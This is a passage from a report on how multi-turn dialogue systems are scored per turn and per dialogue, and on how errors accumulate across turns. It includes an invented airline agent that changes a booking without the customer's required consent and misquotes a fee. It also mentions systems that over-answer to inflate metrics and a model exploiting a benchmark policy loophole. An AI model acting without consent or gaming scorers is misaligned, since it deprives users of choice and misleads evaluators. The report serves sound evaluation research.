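# Turn-level and dialogue-level evaluation of multi-turn dialogue systems, and how errors accumulate across turns

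## Turns, dialogues and what gets scored

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or voice. Many such systems perform tasks such as booking tables, changing flights or processing returns. Evaluators can give a turn-level score to a single reply, judged in the context of what came before it, or a dialogue-level score to the whole conversation. The two scores often differ because a conversation can reach the right outcome through replies that contain false statements or break rules.

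Task-oriented dialogue systems differ from open-ended chatbots in having a goal that someone can check. Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019), in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, describe task-oriented dialogues as structured, confined to one domain and ideally short. A social chatbot has no task, and its makers want long conversations. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2023) points out that few turns suggest success when a customer has a simple question, while many turns can suggest success in a social system. Correctness is a bigger difference than length. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018), which came out of Amazon's Alexa Prize for chatbots, says goal-oriented systems are easier to evaluate because task completion is measurable. Whether a joke is funny is a matter of taste, so counting errors through a conversation requires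 facts that can be checked, such as whether a fee is $50.

### What a system does in one turn

In this report, a turn is one user message and everything the system does in response. Papers define turns differently, so their counts are hard to compare. Deriu and colleagues define a turn as belonging to one speaker, and call a user's turn plus the system's turn an "exchange". In *τ-bench*, a widely used test of customer-service agents, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) count each message and each tool call as a separate turn. A system that makes three database calls and then replies has taken four turns by their count but one by the definition above.

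Within a turn, the system reads the user's message, reads from or writes to its backend (the database or tools it uses) and replies. *TD-EVAL* (Acikgoz, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order, in which the system converts the conversation so far into a database query, then combines the results with the user's request to decide what to say. Older systems split this work among four components. Given "I'd like an Italian somewhere near the museum", the first component extracts the values food = Italian and near = museum. The second merges them into a running record of what the user wants, the third picks an action, such as recommending a restaurant or asking about price, and the fourth puts that action into words. Because the record carries over from turn to turn, mistakes in it can carry over too.

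In a current system a single language model does most of this. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations*, define an LLM-based agent as a language model with added tools, memory and planning, so that it can decide when to look something up or act. The agent's instructions include a policy, meaning the written rules it must follow. (In reinforcement learning, and in much of the older work on dialogue, "policy" means the procedure by which a system picks its next action.) The airline part of τ-bench is a small example. Its database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the agent has six tools that can change it. The policy tells the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit yes from the customer before making it. The software enforces some rules and leaves others to the agent. For instance, the policy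 forbids changing a basic economy flight, but the software lets the agent do it and gives no error message.

The customer in these tests is usually a user simulator, a program that plays the user from a hidden set of instructions. Most simulators are now language models. Yao and colleagues used a version of GPT-4, which received the agent's messages but none of its tool calls. Simulated customers are cheap and repeatable, but *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that they are unreliable stand-ins for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes a way to check this by replacing the simulator with humans while keeping the agent and the scoring the same.

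### An invented airline conversation

In this invented example, a customer wants to move a Tuesday flight to Wednesday. The airline's policy sets a $50 change fee for this ticket and, like the policy in τ-bench, requires an explicit yes before any change to a booking.

| System turn | What the agent does | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the booking and reads back the flight | 1 | The details match the database |
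| 2 | Tells the customer that a change costs $75 | 0 | The fee is $50 |
| 3 | Offers two Wednesday flights, at 9:40 and 11:15 | 1 | Both have seats, and the ticket allows both |
| 4 | Learns that the customer likes the 9:40, changes the booking at once and replies that it is working on the request | 0 | The agent neither listed the details nor waited for a yes |
| 5 | Reports, when the customer asks for news, that the booking is now on the 9:40 | 1 | The report is true |

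The booking tool charges the correct $50 whatever the agent said in turn 2, so the database ends up with the right flight and the right charge. The outcome score depends only on this end result, so it is 1. The turn marks are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Both mistakes are hidden errors, meaning that they don't affect the outcome score.

Neither mistake was harmless. Another customer might have given up when told $75, which would have left the database in the wrong state, and this customer never had the chance to say no.

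### Unit, evidence and standard

Whoever designs a score makes three choices, and the label "turn-level" describes only one of them. The usual explanation for the gap between those two results, that one score is turn-level and the other is not, is therefore incomplete.

The unit of evaluation is what receives the score, either one turn or one dialogue. An evaluator can score a whole dialogue from a finished transcript, without talking to the system. *ComperDial* (2024) does roughly this. A model generates its reply at each turn from the dialogue history, and the complete set of replies then receives one score, with no live conversation. *Unstructured Text Enhanced Open-domain Dialogue System* (2024), a survey, instead ties the unit to the procedure, defining turn-level evaluation as offline and dialogue-level evaluation as one that involves talking to the system.

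The evidence is what the scorer gets to see, and it determines which mistakes the scorer can find in the airline chat. At turn 4, a scorer who reads only the messages so far sees a customer stating a preference and an agent promising to deal with it, which looks fine. The tool log shows that the agent had already changed the booking. A scorer without the log but with the whole transcript can work this out from turn 5, where the agent reports a change the customer never agreed to. A scorer who sees only the final database can't detect this mistake. To find the wrong fee in turn 2, the scorer needs the policy, because even the whole transcript doesn't reveal the error. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the main distinction here, between the transcript, which is the full record of an attempt, and the outcome, which is the state of the environment afterwards. For example, an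 agent's message that it has booked a flight is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists.

Finally, the scorer needs a standard to compare the evidence against. This can be a reference answer, a method that Deriu and colleagues trace to work published in 1990, or a rule, such as the one about confirmation. It can also be the user's opinion, and the airline customer might well be pleased to have got the flight for $25 less than the agent quoted. Anthropic reports a real case in which standards conflicted. Its model Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, found a loophole in the policy of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, while handling a flight booking. The test as written counted the attempt as a failure, although Anthropic thought the solution was better for the user.

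Model judges, which are language models that score another system's turns or conversations, now do much of this scoring. The evaluator sets the unit, evidence and standard in the judge's prompt. For example, *LLM-Eval* (2023) includes a prompt that asks for a score for a single reply and supplies a human-written reference reply, one that omits the reference, and one that asks for a score for the whole dialogue. Removing the reference changes the standard but not the unit. Anthropic considers model judges flexible but notes that they can give different answers on different runs and need calibration against human graders.

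### Why a turn score needs the past

A scorer may need to read earlier turns to judge a single turn. When the customer says that the 9:40 looks good, a scorer cannot tell whether the agent picked the right flight without knowing what it offered in turn 3. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) calls a turn referential when the correct answer depends on something that exists only in the system's earlier output. A self-contained turn can be scored without that output because the user's own messages determine the answer. In conversations with tools, the information a scorer needs is often the result of an earlier database call, which the user never sees.

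*Context Does Matter* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024) measured how seeing earlier messages affects human ratings of a reply. Crowdworkers rated the same replies, taken from 40 conversations about films in which a person played the recommender, with none, some or all of the earlier messages. Workers who saw no earlier messages rated more replies as relevant, apparently because they had no grounds for objecting. Agreement between raters on relevance rose with context, from 0.53 to 0.61 to 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement on usefulness rose from 0.64 to 0.68, then fell to 0.56 with the full history. When rating usefulness, workers also saw the user's next message, which already gave them good evidence of how the user had received the reply. The study is small, and films are a matter of taste, but it gives a reason to distrust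 any turn score from a scorer who saw only the reply, since the bias favours the system.

Acikgoz and colleagues score each turn in context. Their model judge receives the user's message, the conversation so far, the database result and the system's reply. It rates the reply from 1 to 5 on how well it fits the conversation, how faithfully it uses the database and whether it follows the policy.

### Building a dialogue score

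A dialogue-level score can also be calculated from turn marks. The simplest method is to average them, which *Software-Based Dialogue Systems* (2021) mentions as a use for questionnaires in which people rate each response. The invented conversation averages 0.6. An evaluator who requires every turn to be right would give it 0, and one who cares more about unauthorised changes than about misquoted fees would give turn 4 more weight. These dialogue-level scores all use the same five marks, but none equals the outcome score of 1.

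Outcome scores vary too. In τ-bench, the score for a conversation is r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1. The first factor is 1 if the final database matches the one correct end state. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of information that the task's author listed as required, which a program checks by searching for the exact characters. The score of 1 in the invented example corresponds to r_action alone. If the task's author had listed "50" as a required output, the agent's wrong fee of "$75" would have made r_output, and therefore the whole score, 0. The score would still not have detected the missing confirmation. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can earn full marks after issuing a return without the user's explicit consent.

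The practice continues in the airline tasks of τ³-bench, a later version that repairs faults in the earlier ones. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) found in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* that these tasks' descriptions of expected behaviour typically give only the final result, such as whether the agent should approve a cancellation.

### Accumulation and propagation

Error accumulation is the growth in the number of errors, or in the harm they do, as a conversation gets longer, whatever the cause. In the airline chat, the running count of errors after each turn is 0, 1, 1, 2, 2. A running count can never fall, so a rise is little evidence that the system is getting worse. For example, a system with a constant 40% chance of error on each turn will make about two errors in five turns and eight in twenty.

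Error propagation is a narrower claim: an error at one turn makes errors at later turns more likely. Nothing in the airline chat points to it. The agent needed a yes in turn 4 whether the fee was $50 or $75, and quoting the wrong fee gave it no reason to skip the question. Now change the ending. Suppose that in turn 5 the agent also tells the customer what the change cost, takes the figure from its own message in turn 2, and says $75. The marks become 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, and the last mistake is a copy of the first one. (Deriu and colleagues also write of errors propagating from one component of an older system to the next, but that can happen inside a single turn.)

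Language models are likely to carry errors forward because their input includes their own earlier replies. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, describes how a model that answers one early turn wrongly can go on to produce fluent, mutually consistent replies that all rest on the same false state. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* gives an example in which an assistant wrongly takes a prepaid balance to be zero and later returns to that reading, even after the user has corrected it. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that models may rely too heavily on their own incorrect turns.

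An error rate that rises over a conversation doesn't prove that earlier errors cause later ones. Şenol warns that the questions themselves may get harder over a long conversation, which would lower accuracy even if no error caused another. Customer-service work is prone to this confusion because the rule about confirmation applies only when the agent is about to change the database, and such changes tend to come late, after the lookups and the questions about price. An agent that is bad at asking for confirmation will therefore look as if it is getting worse over the conversation. A single transcript can't show that one error made another more likely, because that is a claim about rates. To show that the wrong fee in turn 2 caused the wrong fee in turn 5, an evaluator would have to run turn 5 many times with the original message in the history and many times with a corrected one, and compare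 how often the agent gets the fee wrong.

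## Turn scores and dialogue scores before language-model agents

The first shared test of airline-information systems scored single turns rather than whole conversations. In June 1990 several research groups funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested their systems on ATIS, a task in which people ask an airline database about flights and fares. According to *Developing an Evaluation Methodology for Spoken Language Systems* (Bates, Boisen and Makhoul, 1990), the organisers took 90 queries from recorded sessions in which a hidden person, the "wizard", helped to produce the answers. All 90 were "Class A" queries, which could be understood alone and had one correct answer in the database. This excluded queries such as "What classes of service are available on those flights?", where "those" refers to an earlier answer.

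For each query, the organisers wrote a database command that returned the canonical answer, the minimum information needed to be marked right. A program compared this answer with the system's output and marked the output right, wrong or not answered. Because the program ignored extra information, a system could be marked right every time by printing a flight's airline, times and meals in reply to any question about it. Bates and colleagues called this "over-answering", and it appears again in tests thirty years later.

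Class A scoring ignores earlier turns, although conversation had shaped even these queries. For example, 23 of the 90 were questions about what a code or abbreviation meant, which users typically asked after seeing the code in a previous answer.

### Two proposals for queries that need context

Hirschman, Dahl and colleagues (1990), in *Beyond Class A*, counted the queries that the restriction to Class A excluded. Of 774 training queries, 490 (63%) were purely Class A, 145 depended on context and 129 had no answer in the database, with some queries in more than one group. Since systems were getting 50–60% of Class A queries right, they were correctly answering only 30–40% of what users asked.

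Context-dependent queries are hard to score because a mistake on one turn can cause a failure on the next. In an example from the paper, a user asks for flights from Atlanta to Denver before 11, and the system wrongly replies that there are none. The next query in the recording is "Show me the cheapest one." The system fails this query too because it has no flights to choose from, even if it can normally find the cheapest flight in a list.

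Hirschman and colleagues proposed repairing the history after every turn. Once the scorer has marked the system's answer to a query, the system discards the context from its own answer and loads the recorded query and the table of flights that the original user saw. In the Atlanta example, the system would get the correct list back before having to find the cheapest flight. This test on reference history stops most early errors from spreading. A system that misread the first query might still carry the misreading forward, because the recorded answer doesn't always reveal what the query meant. The paper also proposed measuring user satisfaction, how well the task was completed and how long it took, so turn scores and dialogue scores appear together as early as 1990.

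Bates and Ayuso (1991), in *A Proposal for Incremental Dialogue Evaluation*, thought it was a mistake to check systems against the wizard's answers at every step. They compared it to asking one chess expert to reproduce every move of another expert's past game. Suppose a user asks for flights that arrive after noon, and then for flights that arrive before 5pm. The second request could mean arrivals between noon and five, or all arrivals before five. If the wizard took it the second way, the recorded user may next ask about a morning flight. A system that reasonably took it the first way has already excluded that flight, so its next answer will count as wrong. The recording also doesn't show what a real user would do after the system misunderstood a question, which is to rephrase it. That user may reach the goal in fewer queries than the wizard's user needed.

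Their alternative, the Dialogue Breadth test, measures how many different follow-up questions a system can handle at one point in a conversation. In their illustration, each research group runs 15 opening queries, each with ten second queries written by different people, which makes 150 pairs. Only the answers to the second queries are scored. Each group returns 100 of the 150 pairs, which Bates and Ayuso say lets it leave out many of the pairs in which its system got the opening query wrong. A system could therefore fail five of the 15 opening queries without those failures affecting its results.

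One proposal overwrites early errors, and the other lets the developers drop them. Both make sense for measuring how well a system uses context, but neither could have shown how much damage an early error does, because each removes the conversations in which the damage would appear.

Bates and Ayuso also wanted systems to get credit for caution, so they suggested a new category, "qualified answer", for replies in which the system says it may have misunderstood and gives its best guess. Human judges would decide whether the guess was reasonable.

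### PARADISE

By the mid-1990s evaluators had many measures and no agreed way to combine them. An earlier comparison of two train-timetable agents showed the difficulty. Agent A confirmed details explicitly and completed more tasks, but its conversations were about twice as long as agent B's. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed to settle such trade-offs by finding out which measures predict user satisfaction. (Their companion paper, *Evaluating Interactive Dialogue Systems*, lists the measures then in use, from the number of turns to ratings of whether a single reply suited its context.)

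PARADISE first needs a measure of task success. The evaluator lists the pieces of information that the agent and the user must exchange, such as the departure city and the departure time, and writes down the correct values for each test scenario. After the conversations, P(A) is the share of exchanged values that match the correct ones. P(E) is the share that would match by chance, which the evaluator estimates by taking each value's share of the correct answers, squaring it and adding up the squares. Task success is the kappa statistic:

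κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

The correction for chance makes tasks of different difficulty easier to compare.

The second ingredient is cost, meaning anything the evaluator wants less of. It might be the total number of utterances, or the number of repair utterances, which people and agents spend on correcting misunderstandings. Costs and kappa come in different units, so PARADISE normalises each one by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Writing N for this step, the formula is:

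Performance = α × N(κ) − (w₁ × N(c₁) + w₂ × N(c₂) + …)

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the costs, and α and the w's are weights. The evaluator asks users how satisfied they were, then uses multiple linear regression to find the weights that best predict their ratings from kappa and the costs. Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with 16 hypothetical users, so their figures aren't findings about real users. The number of utterances drops out of the regression, partly because it is closely correlated with the number of repairs (0.91). Kappa gets a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, and together they account for 92% of the variation in satisfaction.

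In a smaller invented case with the same weights, two agents each hold 20 conversations in which they only have to learn the day of travel, which is Tuesday in ten scenarios and Wednesday in the other ten. P(E) is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Agent A gets 18 days right, so its kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8. Agent B gets 16 right, for a kappa of 0.6. But A averages five repair utterances per conversation and B averages three. Normalised across the two agents, A scores 0.71 on both kappa and repairs, and B scores −0.71 on both.

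- Agent A: 0.40 × 0.71 − 0.78 × 0.71 = −0.27
- Agent B: 0.40 × (−0.71) − 0.78 × (−0.71) = 0.27

The less accurate agent wins, because these users mind repairs more than they mind wrong days. (With only two agents, any difference normalises to 0.71 and −0.71, however small it is, so a real study needs many more data points.)

The formula also works on part of a conversation. The evaluator tags each utterance with the piece of information it concerns, then calculates kappa and costs for only the relevant exchanges, such as those that repair the departure city. In the paper's example, agent A scores −0.28 on these exchanges and agent B scores 0.45, which suggests that a designer should copy B's way of repairing that detail. The weights come from satisfaction with whole conversations. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the same things matter in part of a conversation as in the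 whole, and say that this assumption should be tested.

Unlike the ATIS proposals, PARADISE leaves early errors in place and penalises their consequences. A misunderstanding that the agent and user correct adds to the repair cost, and one they never correct lowers kappa. An error that nobody notices may not affect the score. In the airline conversation of the previous section, the false $75 fee would lower kappa only if the evaluator had listed the fee as information to exchange. The missing confirmation isn't a piece of information and prompted no repair, so it would not lower the score unless the evaluator had defined unauthorised changes as a cost.

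A designer also can't tell from a single score for the whole conversation which reply to fix. *Spoken Dialogue Evaluation for the Bell Labs Communicator System* (2002) criticizes dialogue-level measures for this and reports a study in which untrained raters judged the system's responses turn by turn.

### Inform, Success and the placeholder

Later researchers needed scores that a program could calculate without users. Many calculated them using MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,438 written conversations that Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) gathered from crowd workers. The workers wrote the messages of a tourist in Cambridge and of a clerk with a database of hotels, restaurants, trains and other services. Several workers could contribute to the same conversation after reading the earlier messages. Conversations that covered several of these domains averaged about 15 messages. MultiWOZ counts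 each message as a turn, so this is fewer than eight turns by the definition used here.

Each tourist had a written goal with two kinds of content. Some details narrow the search, such as a cheap restaurant in the centre. Others are facts to ask for, such as the address. The Inform rate concerns the first kind and the Success rate adds the second. Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, explain how to calculate them:

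1. The system reads the recorded conversation up to a user message and writes the next reply, with placeholders where names and facts would go, as in "NAME is located at ADDRESS".
2. If the reply contains a placeholder for a venue's name or a train's number, the scoring program searches the database using the current record of what the user wants. It stores the matches as the system's offer, replacing any earlier offer in that domain.
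3. The program also notes which requested facts have appeared as placeholders so far.
4. At the end, the conversation counts towards the Inform rate if the last offer in every domain fits the goal.
5. It counts towards the Success rate if, in addition, a placeholder has appeared for every fact the user wanted.

Both rates are therefore dialogue-level scores, although the system never holds a conversation. Nekvinda and Dušek give an example in which the tourist wants a cheap Chinese restaurant, its address and its postcode. The system first asks which area the user prefers, then says it has booked NAME at ADDRESS, and later supplies POST, the postcode. The conversation counts as a success because the offers fit the goal and both the address and the postcode have appeared. But the system claimed to have made a booking without asking for a day, a time or the number of people, all of which the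 human clerk asked for at that point, and neither rate reflects this.

Placeholders hide a different kind of mistake. Researchers adopted them so that errors in venue names wouldn't affect the evaluation, but the evaluation also misses wrong addresses, because a reply containing ADDRESS gets credit whatever address the system would have given. If the airline agent had written its replies this way, "a change costs $75" would have become "a change costs FEE", and a scorer couldn't have told whether the amount was wrong.

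The rates also depended on the script used to calculate them. Nekvinda and Dušek rescored 13 systems with a single script and found that researchers' scripts had differed in ways that affected the scores. When several restaurants matched, some scripts picked one at random, while others accepted the whole list if it overlapped at all with the correct list. Some ignored the user's other requirements once a name had appeared, and some used the correct annotations to supply information that the system should have worked out itself. The table gives five of the Success rates.

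| System | Published Success rate (%) | Rescored by Nekvinda and Dušek (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UBAR | 81.8 | 70.3 |
| SOLOIST | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| DAMD | 60.4 | 47.6 |
| HDSA | 68.9 | 79.4 |
| LAVA | 94.8 | 93.5 |

UBAR's published nine-point lead over SOLOIST becomes a two-point deficit. LAVA, which was given the correct record of the user's wishes at every turn, scored higher than the human clerks, whose replies scored 90.9% on the same script. In both examples that Nekvinda and Dušek print, LAVA's reply lists the name, address, postcode and phone number all at once. This looks like the over-answering seen in 1990, and it raises the Success score.

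Researchers usually reported a turn-level score as well. BLEU, borrowed from machine translation, measures how many short word sequences a reply shares with the clerk's recorded reply, so a different but equally good reply tends to score low. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022) report in *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* that the system MTTOD had an average BLEU score of 19.47 out of 100, although 4,686 of its 7,372 replies scored below 1.

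### Recorded history or live conversation

The tests so far differ in what happens after the system makes a mistake. There are three common designs.

| Design | Earlier system replies | User's messages | An early mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference history | Recorded | Recorded | Disappears before the next turn |
| Replayed user | The system's own | Recorded | Stays, but the user can't react to it |
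| Live or simulated conversation | The system's own | Written in response to each reply | Stays, and the user can correct it or be misled by it |

Reference history gives every system the same test, and the test is easy to run and repeat. One drawback, unrelated to errors, is that the recording fits only one way of conducting the conversation. Nekvinda and Dušek note that a system often has to name a venue at the one turn where the recorded conversation calls for it. Cheng and colleagues call the general problem "policy mismatch". In their example, the recorded clerk asks a diner about price, while the system under test asks about area. Both questions are reasonable, but the diner's recorded reply, "Expensive would be great", answers only the one about price.

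To measure the effect, Cheng and colleagues tested three systems with recorded user messages and again with a user simulator, a language model trained on MultiWOZ. Success rose with the simulator for all three, from 82.8% to 92.0% for UBAR, from 79.9% to 86.2% for PPTOD and from 85.4% to 91.0% for MTTOD. UBAR replaced MTTOD as the system with the highest success. Inform fell slightly for two of the systems. A separate model rated how well neighbouring messages fitted together, and its scores were about 83% for the conversations with recorded users and 96–97% for the simulated ones.

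Some of this gain may come from the simulator being an easy partner, since it was trained on the same conversations as the systems. When Cheng and colleagues then trained MTTOD and the simulator together to maximise the success rate, it reached 97.1%, but the replies became less fluent. One reply was "Cote is cb21uf", which gives only a restaurant's name and postcode.

### Sixteen systems in conversation

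Two years earlier, a larger comparison had found live conversation much harder for systems than recorded tests. In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) built 16 systems for the MultiWOZ tasks. Some had the four separate components described in the previous section, some merged two or more of them, and two were single models. Each system tried to satisfy the same 1,000 user goals by talking with a simulator that followed hand-written rules. A conversation succeeded if, within 20 turns (each one user message and one reply), the system offered something that met all the user's requirements and supplied every requested fact.

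The best system, which used mostly hand-written rules, succeeded in 80.9% of conversations. Replacing only its last component, which turns a chosen action into words, cut this to 43.0%, even though the replacement had a higher BLEU score (51.6) than the original (33.1), which retrieved sentences from the corpus. The ranking also reversed for two versions of the component that records what the user wants. TRADE had the whole record right at 48.6% of turns (a measure called joint goal accuracy) and SUMBT at 46.7%, but in otherwise identical systems, TRADE led to 22.4% success and SUMBT to 27.8%. These are good comparisons because only one component changed and all the systems were tested in the same live setup. They show that a better score for one component on recorded turns doesn't guarantee better conversations.

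Takanobu and colleagues also observe that the two single-model systems did worse live than in "single-turn" tests, and point out that errors can carry over from turn to turn. TSCP fell from 45.3% to 11.8%, and DAMD from 60.4% to 48.5%. These drops are weaker evidence of error accumulation. DAMD's 60.4% is the published Success rate from the table above, so this "single-turn" result is a dialogue-level score for replies written on reference history. The live test changed the history, but it also changed the user's messages and the definition of success, and it required real names and facts in place of placeholders. Any of these changes could have lowered the score. Without any live conversations, Nekvinda and Dušek's stricter script alone lowered DAMD's score to 47.6%.

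Takanobu and colleagues ran nine of the systems on 100 single-domain goals, 100 two-domain goals and 100 three-domain goals. The best system succeeded on 87%, 78% and 69% respectively. An independent 87% chance of success in each domain would give 76% for two domains and 66% for three, so the added domains alone can explain its decline. DAMD succeeded on 65%, 34% and 12%, while the same calculation predicts 42% for two domains and 27% for three. Errors that spread from one domain to the next could explain DAMD's shortfall, but so could the turn limit, as its three-domain conversations averaged 18.6 turns out of a permitted 20.

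Systems also succeeded more often with simulated users than with people. When 100 crowd workers talked to each of five systems, the best system's success rate fell from 80.9% to 62%, though it still ranked first, and DAMD's fell from 48.5% to 23%. Takanobu and colleagues concluded that simulation was good enough for early development but overestimated how well systems would do with people.

Testing systems in live conversation instead of on recorded dialogues lowered scores in 2020 and raised them in 2022. These findings are compatible because live conversation can lower scores by leaving a system's earlier errors in the history, and can raise them by giving the system a user who responds to what it actually said. The studies also used different simulators and systems. The gap between recorded and live scores therefore doesn't measure how far errors spread.

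### What replaced these tests

In an early test, a general-purpose language model also did better in live conversation than on recorded dialogues. Hudeček and Dušek (2023), in *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?*, gave MultiWOZ tasks to an early-2023 version of ChatGPT. With a few examples in its prompt, it reached 44% on the automatic Success rate. When six annotators held 25 conversations with it, they judged 76% successful, with about one clarification or correction per conversation. The sample is small and the annotators used a looser standard than the automatic metric, but they could correct misunderstandings, which a recorded user cannot do.

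These figures all describe systems from 2023 or earlier, so they don't measure how often the agents of 2026 fail. The evaluation methods have also changed. τ-bench and its successors use live conversations with a simulated customer and replace Inform and Success with an outcome score. The agent writes specific fees and flight times in its messages, so anyone who checks the transcript can find false ones. But a live conversation has no recorded reply to compare each turn with, so BLEU can't be used. Evaluators who want turn scores now rely on written rules or on model judges like the one Acikgoz and colleagues built for TD-EVAL.

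## Whether turn scores add up to a dialogue score

Evaluators who score every turn still need a rule for combining the scores, and the choice of rule can change which of two conversations looks better. Suppose two refund agents each hold a ten-turn conversation, and five raters score every turn from 1 to 5. In conversation A, the replies are correct but a little wordy, and every turn averages 4.6. Conversation B also averages 4.6 overall. Every rater gives nine of its turns a 5 but gives the sixth a 1, because the agent refunds $40 when the company owes the customer $400.

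| Rule | A | B | Can good turns make up for a bad one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.6 | 4.6 | Yes, all of them count equally |
| Minimum | 4.6 | 1 | No |
| Product of pass marks (1 for a score of 4 or more, otherwise 0) | 1 | 0 | No |
| Last turn | 4.6 | 5 | Yes, but only the last one |
| Severity-weighted sum of penalties (lower is better) | 4 | 40 | No, but a minor error costs little |

The penalty for a turn is the number of points it lost, multiplied by a weight. If the weight is 10 for sending the wrong amount of money and 1 for anything else, A's ten slightly wordy replies add up to a penalty of 10 × 0.4 = 4, and B's one wrong refund gets a penalty of 10 × 4 = 40. If every weight were 1, both would get 4 and tie again. Someone has to decide how much worse a wrong refund is than a wordy reply. Using the mean also involves such a decision, because it treats one wrong refund as exactly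 as bad as ten slightly wordy replies.

The rules also respond differently to dialogue length. If B's agent adds ten faultless turns, its mean rises to 4.8, although the customer is still $360 short. The minimum and the product tend to fall with length, since each extra turn is another chance to make an error. An agent that independently passes 98% of its turns gets through ten turns without a failure 82% of the time and twenty turns 67% of the time. With pass/fail marks, the minimum and the product are always equal, and both give the same score whether the agent gets one refund wrong or five.

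Benchmarks for language models combine turn scores in different ways, so published dialogue scores partly depend on the method used. According to *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit that runs several multi-turn benchmarks in one format, Multi-IF takes the mean across turns, while MT-Bench-101 and SafeDialBench take the minimum. The toolkit uses the minimum by default so that a conversation's score reflects its failures.

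*DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to people in crisis, scores only the final turn. When its researchers instead gave credit for a criterion met at any turn, 13.5% more of the criteria counted as met, and agreement with clinicians fell from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.61. But the clinicians were told to grade the final turn. As the paper acknowledges, the higher agreement therefore shows that the scoring follows this rule faithfully, but not whether the rule is right.

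### Raters who keep a running score

One way to find a better rule is to study how people judge conversations as they unfold. Schmitt, Schatz and Minker (2011), in *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction*, introduced the Interaction Quality scheme. Three advanced students scored 4,885 exchanges in 200 calls to a bus-information line in Pittsburgh. An exchange is a system prompt followed by the caller's answer, so it begins with the system, unlike a turn as defined here. Every call starts at 5. The score normally moves by at most one point per exchange, but it can drop two points for sudden frustration or go straight to 1 if the conversation collapses. After a long bad stretch, raters should raise the score slowly.

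Each exchange's score already reflects the earlier exchanges, so averaging the scores would count an early problem again at every later exchange where it still affects the rating.

The scheme works better for a misheard bus stop than for a wrong refund. In conversation B, the wrong refund would normally lower the score from 5 to 4, and one good turn could raise it back to 5. Raters also have to take the caller's point of view, so a refund that is too small might not lower the score at all if the customer hasn't noticed the error.

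The three raters agreed much better on whether a call was going well or badly than on the exact score. Their rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means two raters put the exchanges in the same order, but kappa was only 0.31. In 21% of exchanges all three gave different scores, and Schmitt and colleagues used the median. In a later laboratory study, 38 callers scored their own exchanges during 128 calls. In *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2013) compared these scores with experts' scores for the same 2,897 exchanges and found a rank correlation of 0.66. They recommend using experts, who are cheaper and don't have to interrupt a call to rate it.

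### Predicting users' ratings from turn scores

Keeping a running score is harder when a conversation changes topic, for example from cinema tickets to the weather to a taxi. Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations*, therefore had experts score each turn separately and asked users to rate the whole conversation. Their data covered 3,129 conversations with Amazon's Alexa, with 20,167 turns across 28 domains.

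An earlier study, *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), used the average predicted turn score to help predict users' ratings, and an average gives every turn equal weight. Bodigutla and colleagues thought users don't weigh turns equally, so they built a neural network that learns a weight for each turn. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with users' ratings, compared with 0.63 for a model of the older kind.

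This is weak evidence for unequal weights. The margin of error on both figures is about 0.06. The new network also had information about the wording of the conversation, and a network with that information but no weighted turn scores reached 0.66. In one 12-turn conversation that the paper prints, the network gives bad turns more weight than good ones, but the weights range only from 0.073 to 0.090, and equal weights would be 0.083. The weighted average of its turn scores for that conversation, 2.54, is therefore close to the plain average, 2.65.

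*Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2022) compared turn-level and dialogue-level judgments more directly. Five crowdworkers from a pool of 32 judged each of 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. They rated three selected replies from each conversation for relevance and interest. They then rated the whole conversation on four qualities, such as whether the person seeking a film accepted a suggestion, and gave it an overall score from 1 to 5.

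The two turn-level ratings together explained 58% of the variation in overall scores, and the four dialogue-level ratings explained 83%. Adding the turn-level ratings to the dialogue-level ones raised this only to 84%. The comparison favours the dialogue level, however, because workers rated only three turns per conversation and gave the dialogue-level ratings at the same stage as the overall score.

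The ratings also suggest that good turns can make up for bad ones. Of the relevant replies, 96% were in conversations that workers found satisfactory overall, but so were 43% of the irrelevant ones. A successful suggestion in the final turn counted more towards overall satisfaction than earlier ones. In their comments, workers said they were satisfied as long as the seeker got a good suggestion, even if it took extra turns. Scoring each conversation by its lowest turn score would have failed those conversations. But a bad film suggestion wastes only a few seconds of the seeker's time, so we can infer little from these ratings about how workers would judge a wrong refund.

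### Dialogue labels against four rules

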